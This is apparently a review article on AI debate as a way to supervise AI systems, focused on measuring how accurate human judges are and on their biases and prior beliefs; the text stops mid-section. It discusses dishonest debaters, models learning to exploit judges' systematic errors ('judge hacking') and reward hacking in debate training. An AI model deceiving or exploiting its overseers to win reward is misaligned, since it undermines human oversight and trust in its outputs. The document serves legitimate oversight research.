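# Human judges in AI debate: how good they are, and whether training or domain experts make them better

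## AI debate and the work of its judge

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers to a question. A judge, either a person or another model, reads the exchange and picks the winner. Developers can use this verdict to train the debaters by rewarding the side that won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

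The method depends heavily on the judge. In training, the debaters have no separate source of truth, so they learn whatever wins verdicts. Anyone who wants to use human judges therefore needs to know how often they pick the right side and whether anything makes them more accurate.

### Why people cannot simply check the answer

Developers train most chat models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or rank a model's outputs, and the training pushes the model toward the outputs they prefer. This works as long as people can tell a good output from a bad one. Irving and colleagues sort tasks into three groups by how much a person can contribute. The first group is tasks a person can demonstrate, such as labelling an image. The second is tasks that are too hard to demonstrate but easy to judge, such as controlling a robot's joints to make it do a backflip,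 which hardly anyone could do but anyone can recognise. The third is tasks a person can neither demonstrate nor judge, because the behaviour is too complicated to follow or the answer has a flaw too subtle to spot.

Such tasks are already common. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that research on making AI safe also includes many tasks with no clear criteria for success, on which human judgement goes wrong in consistent ways. AI systems' past performance is a poor guide too, because they can solve expert-level problems and still fail in ways that people find unintuitive, as *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues)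 points out. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) adds that if the people giving feedback cannot tell true outputs from false ones, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight.

Why would a person's direct answer be wrong in the first place? Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, give four reasons:

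1. **Bias.** People often answer from fast intuition, which carries cognitive biases and ethical ones, such as favouring their own group.
2. **Missing knowledge.** Whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice can depend on details of both medicine and law. Some questions need more fields than any one person has mastered.
3. **Limited capacity.** Designing the best transit system for a city takes more computation than a person can do, certainly in a short time.
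4. **Correctness that depends on a community.** In a trust game, one player hands money to another, who decides how much to give back. In one community the correct thing may be to return at least half, and in another something else. An outsider may not know, and even insiders may give a misleading answer if the question asks what most players do instead of what they should do.

Irving and Askell hold that these cases still have a right answer, which is roughly the one the person would give if their biases were pointed out and they had all the relevant knowledge and unlimited time to think. Debate aims to get close to that answer with less effort. It looks most promising for missing knowledge and limited capacity, because a well-informed debater can supply the fact or do the working. Bias is harder to deal with because the person judging the debate is the one who has it.

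### One debate, from question to reward

In a debate, both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains the other loses.

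Irving and Askell give the example of an assistant that helps someone decide where to go on holiday. One debater, Red, suggests Alaska, and the other, Blue, suggests Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it is warmer, so Blue would win if the debate ended here. Red then says that the judge can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time, which makes Alaska look like the better choice. Blue replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. Red has no answer, so the judge chooses Bali and Blue wins.

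The judge's opinion changed twice in four statements. The judge had to recognise that the passport mattered, and then that the faster service solved the problem, but did not need to know about passport processing beforehand.

The verdict then becomes a training signal. Blue gets a reward, Red gets a matching penalty, and reinforcement learning makes each more likely to play in ways that win. Both debaters can be copies of one model, so over many games that model learns that opening with Alaska loses to a good opponent and starts to open with Bali. After training, the user needs only the opening answer, so nobody has to hold the debate. People also don't need to judge every training debate. Irving and colleagues suggest training a second model to predict human verdicts and using it to judge most debates, with occasional checks in which a person judges the same debate as the predictor.

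The holiday debate skipped nearly everything relevant to the choice, including the beaches, the price and the jet lag. Red could have said that Bali is too hot, and Blue could have replied that this traveller prefers too hot to too cold. Red could then have said that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and Blue that it is January. The possible exchanges form an enormous tree, and a debate follows one path through it. Irving and colleagues compare this with the game of Go, where an amateur can learn which of two professionals is probably stronger by watching one game, without understanding the moves. If Red is good at predicting which arguments will win, its choice of the passport argument is evidence that the other arguments would have lost as well. This is also why a debater may not change its answer halfway. If Red switched from Alaska to Hawaii, it would lose, because Bali had been enough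 to beat Alaska.

All this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They support it with a result from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Put an efficient algorithm $H$ in the judge's place. If one system offers an answer $x$ to a question $q$ and $H$ checks it, the method reaches the problems whose solutions are easy to verify, a class called NP. Add an opponent who may make any reply $y$, and the first debater wins only if

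$$\exists x\ \forall y\ \ H(q,x,y)=1,$$

that is, if some statement survives every possible reply. With more rounds the method reaches PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Counting the primes below some huge number shows how. One debater states the total, and also the total for the lower half of the range. If the overall count is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and the opponent says which. They keep halving until a single number is left, and the judge checks whether that number is prime.

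In the proof, though, $H$ is right by definition. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and say that only experiments can settle whether it applies to people. They imagine a debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in which the debaters narrow their dispute to one inference full of terms the judge doesn't know. A person might well see that the conclusion follows from the premises without knowing what a "forgetful functor" is, but might also miss a hidden flaw.

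In an informal trial that Irving and Askell describe, two people who knew theoretical computer science debated a question in front of a layperson, who believed the liar. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater didn't correct the misunderstanding because he or she never learned of it. In a second debate, on quantum computing, the judge could ask questions throughout, and every judge who read the debate picked the truthful side. Two debates are weak evidence, but they suggest that some errors come from the format as much as from the judge.

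### Consultancy, the usual comparison

Researchers usually test whether debate helps by comparing it with consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. In consultancy, the judge talks to a single adviser, the consultant, who argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. The main difference from debate is that the consultant has no opponent. The judge sees both possible answers and can ask questions. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's length limits so that a round contained as much argument as a round of debate.

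They meant consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which one person deals with one expert who may not be truthful. It builds in the dishonesty that might creep into RLHF unnoticed. The even split between right and wrong answers also keeps the comparison with debate fair. In these experiments one debater argues for the right answer and the other for the wrong one, so the judge starts with the same odds in both setups. In the original proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may even agree. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got the same balance by running consultancy for both answers to each question. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that someone deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy.

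Consultancy is probably an easy comparison to beat, however. A judge who always believed the consultant would be right half the time, while a real assistant may be right far more often. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, acknowledge this weakness in their own experiments. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, argue that consultancy is artificially weak when a model has to defend an answer it would not have given. Both teams therefore ran open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for its own answer. Kenton and colleagues found that their AI judges were equally convinced by an open consultant whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. Adding an opponent made the judges much better at catching the wrong choices.

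Kenton and colleagues also had the judge answer alone, and debate had little or no advantage over this on many tasks where the debaters had no information that the judge lacked. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' answers before and after the debate. If debate beats consultancy, judges do better when an adviser who is wrong half the time faces an opponent, but they may not do better than they would with no adviser.

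### Random and systematic error

Judges make random errors, which can favour either side and average out, and systematic errors, which lean the same way across judges or questions and do not average out. A random error occurs when a tired judge misreads "two weeks" as "two months" and gives the holiday debate to Alaska; the next day, the same judge makes a slip that favours the other side. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a systematic error by rewriting one side's arguments in styles, such as heavy jargon, meant to exploit known biases. Across all the styles together, verdicts moved toward that side, though the facts of the case had not changed.

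Collecting more verdicts corrects a judge's random errors but not systematic ones. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from UK AISI, models the human judge as a function that gives a probability for each possible answer to a question. If each independent verdict on a question has a 60% chance of being right, the majority of enough verdicts will almost certainly be right. If the chance is 40%, the majority will almost certainly be wrong, and adding verdicts makes this more likely. The way to avoid a systematic error is to ask the judge a different question, one that people do not systematically get wrong.

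*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines the full argument a developer would need to show that a system trained by debate is safe. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of this argument to secure. They expect random errors to cancel out during training and worry only about systematic ones, which a model can learn to exploit. Carro and colleagues call this failure judge hacking.

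### How good does a judge have to be?

Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier that can make a judge's verdicts better or worse. If a judge will drop a bias once somebody points it out, an honest debater has every reason to point it out, and the verdicts improve. Debate also helps a judge who can check facts but does not know where to look. But if a judge accepts anything that confirms a prejudice, the debaters learn to supply more such material, and the verdicts end up worse than the judge's unaided opinion. Irving and Askell therefore conjecture that there is a threshold of ability above which debate improves judges' verdicts and below which it magnifies their faults. In a 2018 talk, Askell called this the "positive amplification threshold", described it in terms of a person's rationality and goodness, and said it was speculative.

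Irving and colleagues proposed an earlier form of the conjecture in their 2018 paper. They took the complexity result to imply that once judges are good enough, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can do, and they wondered whether people are good enough. Their main worry was belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion.

Irving and Askell have doubts about the threshold, which they call "only intuition". The range between judges who are clearly good enough and judges who clearly are not might be so large that a threshold would be little use for choosing judges. Or the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. They also did not know whether ordinary people are above or below it. Variation between questions would matter most in practice, because a judge's good record on holiday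 plans would not show that they can judge questions about statistics. Judges would need to be tested on the kind of question they are going to decide.

Testing the conjecture is hard because it concerns judges facing debaters who are trying to win. People standing in for AI debaters may lie badly because they lack practice or are reluctant to lie, and catching a poor liar is weak evidence of a judge's skill. Irving and Askell propose training the debaters before measuring the judges, which makes every experiment slower and more expensive.

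Irving and colleagues list several things that might help if people turn out to be below the threshold, including majority votes, better instructions and not using debate for questions that people judge badly. For someone choosing individual judges, the two main options are to train them or to recruit domain experts, people with professional knowledge of the question's field.

The hope that training could improve judges comes from research on forecasting. The Good Judgment Project, a research programme led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, found that some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals, and that brief training in probability still improved people's forecasts a year or two later. Irving and Askell ask whether one could find or train "superjudges" in the same way.

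Domain experts would have the missing knowledge, at least on questions that some human expert can follow. But Irving and Askell warn that knowing a field may be quite different from judging a debate about it well. They cite evidence that expertise reduces bias, but also that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts.

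## How to measure whether a judge is good

Researchers test judges by running debates on questions whose answers the researchers already know and checking whether the judges' verdicts are correct. Debate is meant to settle questions whose answers nobody can check, so testing on known answers needs some justification. The usual one is an approach that Julian Michael calls sandwiching in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The tester picks a judge who knows less than some other people do. If debate brings that judge up to the level of the people who know the answer, it might also help experts do better than they can alone.

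### The steps of a test

1. Choose questions that have a known right answer and a plausible wrong one.
2. Give the debaters information that the judge lacks, and assign the two answers at random.
3. Before the debate, ask the judge how probable each answer is.
4. Run the debate and ask again.
5. Have comparable judges answer similar questions with a consultant, and others answer with no help.

The debaters should get the same instructions whichever answer they are assigned. Khan and colleagues warn against telling an AI debater that its answer is wrong or that it should deceive. Such instructions make a model trained to be honest more likely to give up, and any difference in style between the two sides could reveal to the judge which answer is correct.

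Asking for the judge's opinion before the debate matters because a high final score may reflect only what the judge already knew. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges of claims about COVID-19 were right 63.2% of the time before a debate and 70.1% after it, a gain of 6.9 points. Carro and colleagues' judges finished lower, at 57.6%, but had started at 41.3%, so their gain of 16.3 points was more than twice as large.

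The comparisons in step 5 need fresh questions or fresh judges, because people remember a question they have already answered. Khan and colleagues, for example, measured unaided accuracy on 24 questions that did not appear in their main test. If the two sets of questions differ in difficulty, some of the apparent benefit of debate comes from that difference.

### Choosing the questions

Irving and Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* lists nine things to look for in a task, the last two desirable but not essential. The table applies them to the task used in most tests of human judges. It comes from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them old science-fiction stories. The debaters read the story, and the judge sees only the passages they quote. The right-hand column is based on the version that Michael and colleagues used.

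| Requirement | Why it matters | Does the hidden-story task meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The true answer is known | Otherwise nobody can mark the verdict | Yes. Every reader with unlimited time chose it |
| The false answer is plausible | Otherwise the honest side wins however poor the judge is | Yes. Most readers with 45 seconds got the question wrong |
| The debaters know more than the judge | Otherwise the tester could just ask the judge | Yes. Only the debaters have the story |
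| A full proof is too long for the debate | Otherwise one side could simply write it out | Mostly. Debaters can quote about 2% of the story per round |
| The judge can check some facts | Nobody can usefully debate a coin flip that only the debaters saw | Yes. The software highlights exact quotations |
| There are no "tells" | A person's hesitation may give away a lie, but an AI's won't | Mostly. The judge sees neither speech until both are in, which hides who took longer |
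| There are enough questions, judges and debaters | Small samples settle little | Partly. Each judge can take only one question per story |
| The task tests a known bias | Biased judges may fail in predictable ways | No. Judges have no opinions about a story they haven't read |
| The task is realistic | The results should carry over to real uses | No |

Some of these requirements conflict. Irving and Askell describe the first two as "not too hard" and "not too easy". When everyone agrees on an answer, the alternative often looks silly, and a more plausible alternative may mean that the official answer is doubtful. Even after Michael and colleagues filtered their questions carefully, their debaters rated the official answer as arguable or wrong in about 13% of debates. The team estimated from those ratings that a perfect judge would score about 92.5%, so a judge's score should be compared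 with that figure rather than with 100%.

Realistic tests are also harder to run in large numbers. Irving and Askell built a game in which two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal a single pixel to the judge at the end. Photographs are plentiful and the answers are certain, but the task is unlike anything people would use debate for. A judge can also easily spot the liar by asking both sides to name as many details as they can in 15 seconds, which is hard for a person who is making them up. Debates between domain experts in front of a lay judge would be more realistic, but experts are expensive, and many of them have practice only in telling the truth. Michael and colleagues add that judges of debates on real subjects learn about the topic as they go, so they gradually stop being the uninformed judges the test needs.

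### Scoring the verdicts

Judge accuracy is the simplest score, but it treats a judge who is barely leaning one way the same as one who is certain. Most tests therefore ask for a probability. Michael and colleagues scored each verdict as

$$S=\log_2 p-0.05\,t,$$

where $p$ is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue for another round. The best possible score is zero. The table works this out for a judge who puts 0.9 on the answer they favour and one who puts 0.6, with no extra rounds.

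| Stated probability | Score if right | Score if wrong | Average if right 9 times in 10 | Average if right 6 times in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.15 | −3.32 | −0.47 | −1.42 |
| 0.6 | −0.74 | −1.32 | −0.80 | −0.97 |

The confident judge scores better when right and far worse when wrong. The last two columns show that a judge who is right nine times in ten scores best by saying 0.9, and one who is right six times in ten scores best by saying 0.6, so judges have no reason to exaggerate or hedge. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. Two extra rounds would lower every figure in the table by 0.10.

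The penalty for extra rounds stops judges from prolonging the debate until they have in effect read the story. Michael and colleagues set it at 0.05 per round so that a judge at 0.9 confidence would gain from another round even if it raised their confidence only to 0.92. A judge at 0.6 would have to reach about 0.67 to make up for the penalty, because small changes in confidence near 0.5 add little to the expected score under this rule.

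A judge who gives a probability of 0.5 at the start and stops there scores −1. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges did slightly better than that in debates between people, averaging −0.89, and worse in consultancies with people, averaging −1.24, even though they picked the right answer in 74% of those consultancies. The penalty for rounds accounts for only about 0.2 of the −1.24. The rest comes from judges who were confident and wrong, which accuracy alone would not have shown.

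Khan and colleagues used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability a judge gives an answer and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and always saying 0.5 gives 0.25. A judge who gives an answer 0.9 scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, while a judge who gives it 0.6 scores 0.16 or 0.36. The Brier score penalizes extreme mistakes less than the logarithmic rule does. A judge who puts 0.99 on a wrong answer gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, but a logarithmic score of −6.6, which can greatly worsen the average of an otherwise accurate judge.

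Neither score isolates calibration. On questions with two equally likely answers, someone who always says 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but useless as a judge. To measure calibration, Michael and colleagues sorted verdicts into bands ten points wide and compared the stated confidence in each band with the share of correct verdicts. The average gap was 11 points in debates between people and 17 in consultancies. Judges were overconfident at the top of the scale. In debates where they claimed at least 95% confidence, they were right 88% of the time. But Khan and colleagues' judges were underconfident in debates. Removing their verdicts below 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and on those the judges were 94% accurate when they read finished debates.

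Counting accepted wrong answers separately from rejected right answers also helps when debaters choose their own answers, because a judge who nearly always agrees with the first speaker can look accurate if that speaker is usually right. Elasky and colleagues did this with AI judges. Where debate helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about the same share of right ones. Accepting wrong answers does more harm in training because it rewards the model for flawed reasoning, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

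### What tests of human judges found

Two experiments in 2022 found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about stories. The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds to look at the story. In some rounds they had only the story, in some they also got short extracts chosen by the writers, and in some they got both the extracts and the arguments. On the questions with the most tempting wrong answers, the extracts raised the judges' accuracy from 68.0% to 73.3%, but adding the arguments did not raise it further (71.7%). In a follow-up survey, nearly a quarter of the workers said they chose to ignore the arguments because they didn't trust them.

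One possible explanation was that neither writer had answered the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* by adding a round of counter-arguments. They used a smaller group of judges and gave them five minutes for each judgement. Judges who saw all the arguments were right 72.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for judges who saw only extracts, and the difference was not statistically significant.

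The same experiment shows how much a score can depend on the incentives. Judges could abstain, and the scoring initially favored abstaining when they were less than 60% sure. When the researchers raised this threshold to 75%, judges who saw all the arguments gave fewer right answers (64.7% instead of 72.2%) but also fewer wrong ones (13.3% instead of 20.7%). Two tests with different incentives to abstain can therefore give different accuracies for equally good judges.

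Michael and colleagues changed three things in 2023. Their judges never saw the story, could question the debaters, and could continue the debate for as long as they wanted. Debaters always had to expect another reply, which made lying riskier. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies.

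Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with AI models in 2024. They recruited 30 judges, kept 21 after a trial period, and collected 953 verdicts on 47 questions. Accuracy was 88% in debate, 78% in consultancy and 60% with no help. Judges who could ask the debaters questions did no better than judges who read a finished transcript. Researchers can therefore test judges by having them all read the same debate.

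The two experiments agree closely and are good evidence that people can pick the honest side when the dispute is about a text they can't see. They are weaker evidence about anything else, because their judges were a selected group and the debates included quotations that software had checked. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations in a trial with AI judges, accuracy fell because the debater with the wrong answer could invent things more freely.

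Later studies have mostly tested debate without a hidden text. In that setting, debate gave Kenton and colleagues' AI judges no consistent advantage over answering alone. Elasky and colleagues found that it helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just noting that the critic disagreed. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, human judges read debates about real science and technology and ended up far below 84% accuracy. Someone planning to use lay judges on real questions should not expect the accuracy that judges reached on the stories.

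### Separating the judge's mistakes from the debaters'

A wrong verdict can be the fault of the debaters or the question as well as the judge. Michael and colleagues read every debate that a judge got wrong and labelled the causes, often more than one per debate. In 46% of the mistakes, the honest debater missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument, and in 29%, the dishonest debater exploited a false intuition the judge held. In 13%, the question itself was faulty.

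In 33% of the mistakes, the judge had ended the session too early. Most of these judges stopped after one round, so neither debater could answer the other. The rest changed their minds and stopped before anyone could respond to their new reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round in both situations, or rewarding correct verdicts more heavily. Their scoring rule already favored continuing, but it did not account for the time and effort another round took. These percentages are based on only about 25 wrong verdicts, so 33% is roughly eight debates.

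Khan and colleagues did the same for their AI debates and found an even larger share of debater errors. In 67% of the mistakes, the honest side chose poor quotations, often when the story contained a line that would have settled the question. Judges misread the debate or missed key evidence in 25%, and clicked the wrong answer in 4%.

One judge may score lower than another only because they were assigned worse debaters. Giving all the judges the same transcripts removes this problem. A tester can also ask judges to explain their verdicts, as Khan and colleagues did. Reading the explanations for wrong verdicts can help separate judges who overlooked a clear quotation from those who were never shown it.

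### Why weak debaters make a judge look better

A judge's accuracy also depends on how well the dishonest side lies. In sessions run by Michael and colleagues, judges chose the right answer 60% of the time when a human consultant argued for the wrong one, and 87% of the time when GPT-4, a model from 2023, did. That 87% was higher than their accuracy when GPT-4 argued for the right answer. Testing with GPT-4 alone would have made these judges seem very good at catching liars.

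Khan and colleagues found that models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. If that happened in every debate, any attentive judge would score 100%, and the test wouldn't measure how well the judge copes with a real attempt to deceive.

Weak debaters can also lower a judge's score, because a weak honest debater fails to make its case. When Khan and colleagues gave human judges debates between less persuasive models, the judges were less accurate than with the best models. Whether weak debaters raise or lower the score, it doesn't measure how the judge would do against a skilled liar. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that there may be winning dishonest strategies their debaters never found. Reading the transcripts would not settle this, because the reader would have to invent the missing strategy and then guess whether the judge would have fallen for it.

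It is still unclear how a judge's accuracy changes as debaters improve. With AI judges, Khan and colleagues found that accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive, because the honest side gained more than the dishonest side. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports the same pattern for models trained to win debates. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), however, an AI judge's verdicts became less reliable as training went on. The researchers also tested a deliberately weakened judge with an extra round of rebuttal. It started out less accurate than a stronger judge without the extra round but got worse at a similar rate, and the model trained with it ended up almost as accurate as the one trained with the stronger judge. The researchers suggest that how fast a judge deteriorates may matter more than how good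 it is at the start.

A single accuracy figure can't show whether a judge is good. A better test measures the judge's accuracy with debaters of several strengths to see whether it rises or falls as they get stronger. Consultancy offers a quick check on whether the debaters are strong enough. If consultants who argue for the wrong answer almost never convince the judges, they are too weak at defending wrong answers for the test to be worth much.

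### How many verdicts a test needs

Small tests can easily miss real differences. Suppose a tester wants to know whether judges are right 84% of the time in debate and 74% in consultancy, as in Michael and colleagues' results. The usual standards are a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of finding one that does. The number of verdicts needed in each condition is then roughly

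$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[0.84\times0.16+0.74\times0.26\bigr]}{(0.84-0.74)^2}\approx 256,$$

and a slightly more exact formula gives 260. The 1.96 comes from the 5% standard and the 0.84 in the first bracket from the 80% standard. The difference between the two accuracies appears squared at the bottom, so smaller differences quickly become expensive. Telling 84% from 79% would take about 940 verdicts per condition, while telling 84% from 64% would take only about 70.

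Michael and colleagues had 154 debates and 96 consultancies with human debaters. If the true difference is ten points, an experiment of that size has slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting it. Their result was barely significant (p = 0.04), and remained so when they allowed for differences between judges. The similar gap in Khan and colleagues' larger experiment is stronger evidence for the result than the p-value.

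The formula also assumes that the verdicts are independent, which they rarely are, because a misleading debate will probably mislead several judges. Suppose five judges read each debate and their verdicts have a correlation of 0.2. The number of verdicts needed per condition then rises by a factor of $1+4\times0.2=1.8$, from 260 to about 470. Khan and colleagues' 953 verdicts came from 21 people and 47 questions, so they carry less information than 953 verdicts from separate judges on separate questions. Money is usually better spent on more questions than on more verdicts per question.

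Measuring judges mainly takes people's time. Khan and colleagues' judges spent over a thousand hours making 6,476 judgements, an average of at least nine minutes each. At that rate, two conditions with 260 judgements each would take about 80 hours of judging.

Measuring one person is harder than measuring a group, because all the verdicts must come from that person. After 50 debates, a judge whose true accuracy is 84% could easily have scored anywhere between 74% and 94%. That is precise enough to identify someone who is guessing, but not to rank good judges. Michael and colleagues report that their two best judges were right in all 36 debates they judged between them. If each judged 18, someone with a true accuracy of 84% would have about a 4% chance of a perfect record, so with 19 people taking part, one or two such records could be luck.

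## How to check for prior beliefs and personal experience

A judge's accuracy also depends on what the judge believed before the debate. Prior beliefs hardly matter when the question is about a story the judge can't see. But most people already have an opinion on vaccines or nuclear power, so two careful judges can read the same debate and give opposite verdicts.

A judge's existing opinion sets the odds they start from, and it can also change how much weight they give each argument. A tester needs to separate these two effects, because a judge who reasons well can still reach the wrong verdict from bad starting odds, whereas a change in the weights is often a fault in the judging.

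### The odds a judge starts from

Bayes' rule gives the opinion that a perfectly consistent judge would hold after a debate. If $R$ is the right answer, $W$ the wrong one and $D$ everything the judge reads, then

$$\frac{P(R\mid D)}{P(W\mid D)}=\frac{P(R)}{P(W)}\times\frac{P(D\mid R)}{P(D\mid W)}.$$

The judge's odds on $R$ after the debate are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely this debate would be if $R$ were right than if $W$ were. A judge who is 90% sure of the wrong answer starts at odds of 1 to 9, so only a likelihood ratio above 9 moves this judge past even odds to the right verdict.

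One good argument may not be enough to overcome a judge's prior belief. Suppose a debater makes a claim that would settle the question, and opponents fail to answer such claims in 90% of debates when they are true and in 10% when they are false. The opponent's failure to answer then has a likelihood ratio of 9, so a judge who initially gave the claim a 10% chance of being true should now give it a 50% chance.

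| Starting probability of the right answer | After evidence with a ratio of 4 | After evidence with a ratio of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 57% |
| 40% | 73% | 89% |
| 50% | 80% | 92% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

All four judges in the table respond to the evidence in the same way, but with a ratio of 4, the judge who started at 10% gives the wrong verdict. A tester who has recorded each judge's probability before and after the debate can calculate the ratio by dividing the final odds by the starting odds. The ratio shows how far the debate moved each judge, regardless of the verdict.

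Real judges behave roughly like this. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, judges who began with the wrong answer about a COVID-19 claim switched to the right one in 61.5% of debates when their initial confidence was below 40 out of 100, but in only 33.3% when it was above 70.

### How belief changes the weight of an argument

In *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* (Deans-Browne and Singmann, 2026), participants said how true they thought eight political claims were, such as that abortion should be legal, and rated the quality of one argument for each. They could tell good arguments from bad ones, but their agreement with the claim had a larger maximum effect on the ratings than the argument's quality did. In the first of the three experiments, the effect of belief was about three times that of quality, according to *People struggle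 to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025).

In the third experiment, the researchers wrote arguments that contradicted themselves. The left-leaning and right-leaning versions used nearly the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Participants preferred the version that matched their own politics. Both versions contained almost identical evidence, so its quality can't explain why the two groups' preferences differed.

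*Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments* (Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 112 Americans, gives a better idea of the size of the effect. It used a six-point scale for quality and a seven-point scale for belief. Good arguments scored 0.68 points higher than self-contradictory ones. Each step up the belief scale added 0.20 points to the quality score, so going from the bottom to the top added 1.2.

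However, the 1.2 difference is between people at opposite extremes. Two people three steps apart would differ by only 0.6, slightly less than the effect of quality. The result also depends on how bad the bad arguments were. The experiments show that belief has a large effect, but that it is larger than the effect of quality only for these arguments and these extremes.

Deans-Browne and colleagues found no sign that people with strong beliefs were worse at telling good arguments from bad. Belief raised or lowered the ratings of good and bad arguments by similar amounts. This is fairly good news for debate, because a judge whose beliefs favor one side can still notice when the other side argues much better. However, an honest debater arguing against the judge's beliefs would need a clear lead to win.

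It can be rational to let a belief influence the rating. Someone who reads a tidy proof that 1 = 2 is right to suspect a mistake before finding it. But a judge should not count the same belief twice. If a judge starts at odds of 1 to 9 for the correct answer and reads evidence with a ratio of 12, Bayes' rule gives odds of 12 to 9, or 57%, and the right verdict. If the judge also halves the ratio because the evidence contradicts their belief, the odds become 6 to 9, or 40%, and the verdict is wrong.

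A tester can check whether prior beliefs affect how judges weigh arguments by comparing judges who started out right with judges who started out wrong on the same debates. If prior beliefs affect only the starting odds, both groups should change their odds by about the same factor toward the right answer. If the group that started out wrong moves less, its members are probably discounting what they don't want to hear. The comparison is rough because people state probabilities loosely and answers of 0% or 100% give infinite odds, though capping answers at 1% and 99% avoids the second problem.

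Participants in these experiments read single arguments rather than AI debates, so there was no opponent to point out the flaws. Most of the claims were about what the law or society should be like, so they had no right answer that an opponent could have led participants to.

### What personal experience adds

Personal experience gives a judge an opinion, but it is also evidence. Suppose two debaters dispute whether a drug causes a rash in 1% or 5% of patients, and the judge's brother took it and got the rash. His case is five times as likely if the rate is 5% than if it is 1%, so the judge has some reason to favor 5%. Then a debater cites a trial in which 10 of 1,000 patients got the rash. That result is about 55 billion times as likely if the rate is 1%. A judge who still favors 5% because of the brother is giving that one case far too much weight.

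An anecdote from a debater deserves even less weight. If a million people have taken the drug, at least ten thousand have had the rash at either rate. A debater who looks for a distressing case will therefore always find one, so the likelihood ratio of such a story is close to 1.

Little direct evidence shows how judges of AI debates treat anecdotes. People in persuasion experiments tend to rate arguments as stronger when the topic affects them personally, but those experiments used written arguments, not AI debates. The debaters in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* hardly used stories. Their most common strategy by far was to cite conflicting evidence, which two AI raters both detected for about 67% of the claims. The lack of stories may only reflect how chat models usually write. A debater that learned from judges' verdicts would presumably tell more stories if judges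 rewarded them.

The researchers also grouped their judges by belief, which doesn't separate people who had been seriously ill with COVID-19 from people who had only read about it. Two judges who both give an answer an 80% chance of being right may respond very differently to a statistic if one of them was in hospital with the disease. Until somebody tests this, it makes sense to ask judges about their experience and record it separately from their beliefs.

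### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

For the same study, the researchers surveyed 650 people in the United States and chose 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. The judges assessed claims that experts had already checked against journal articles, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones.

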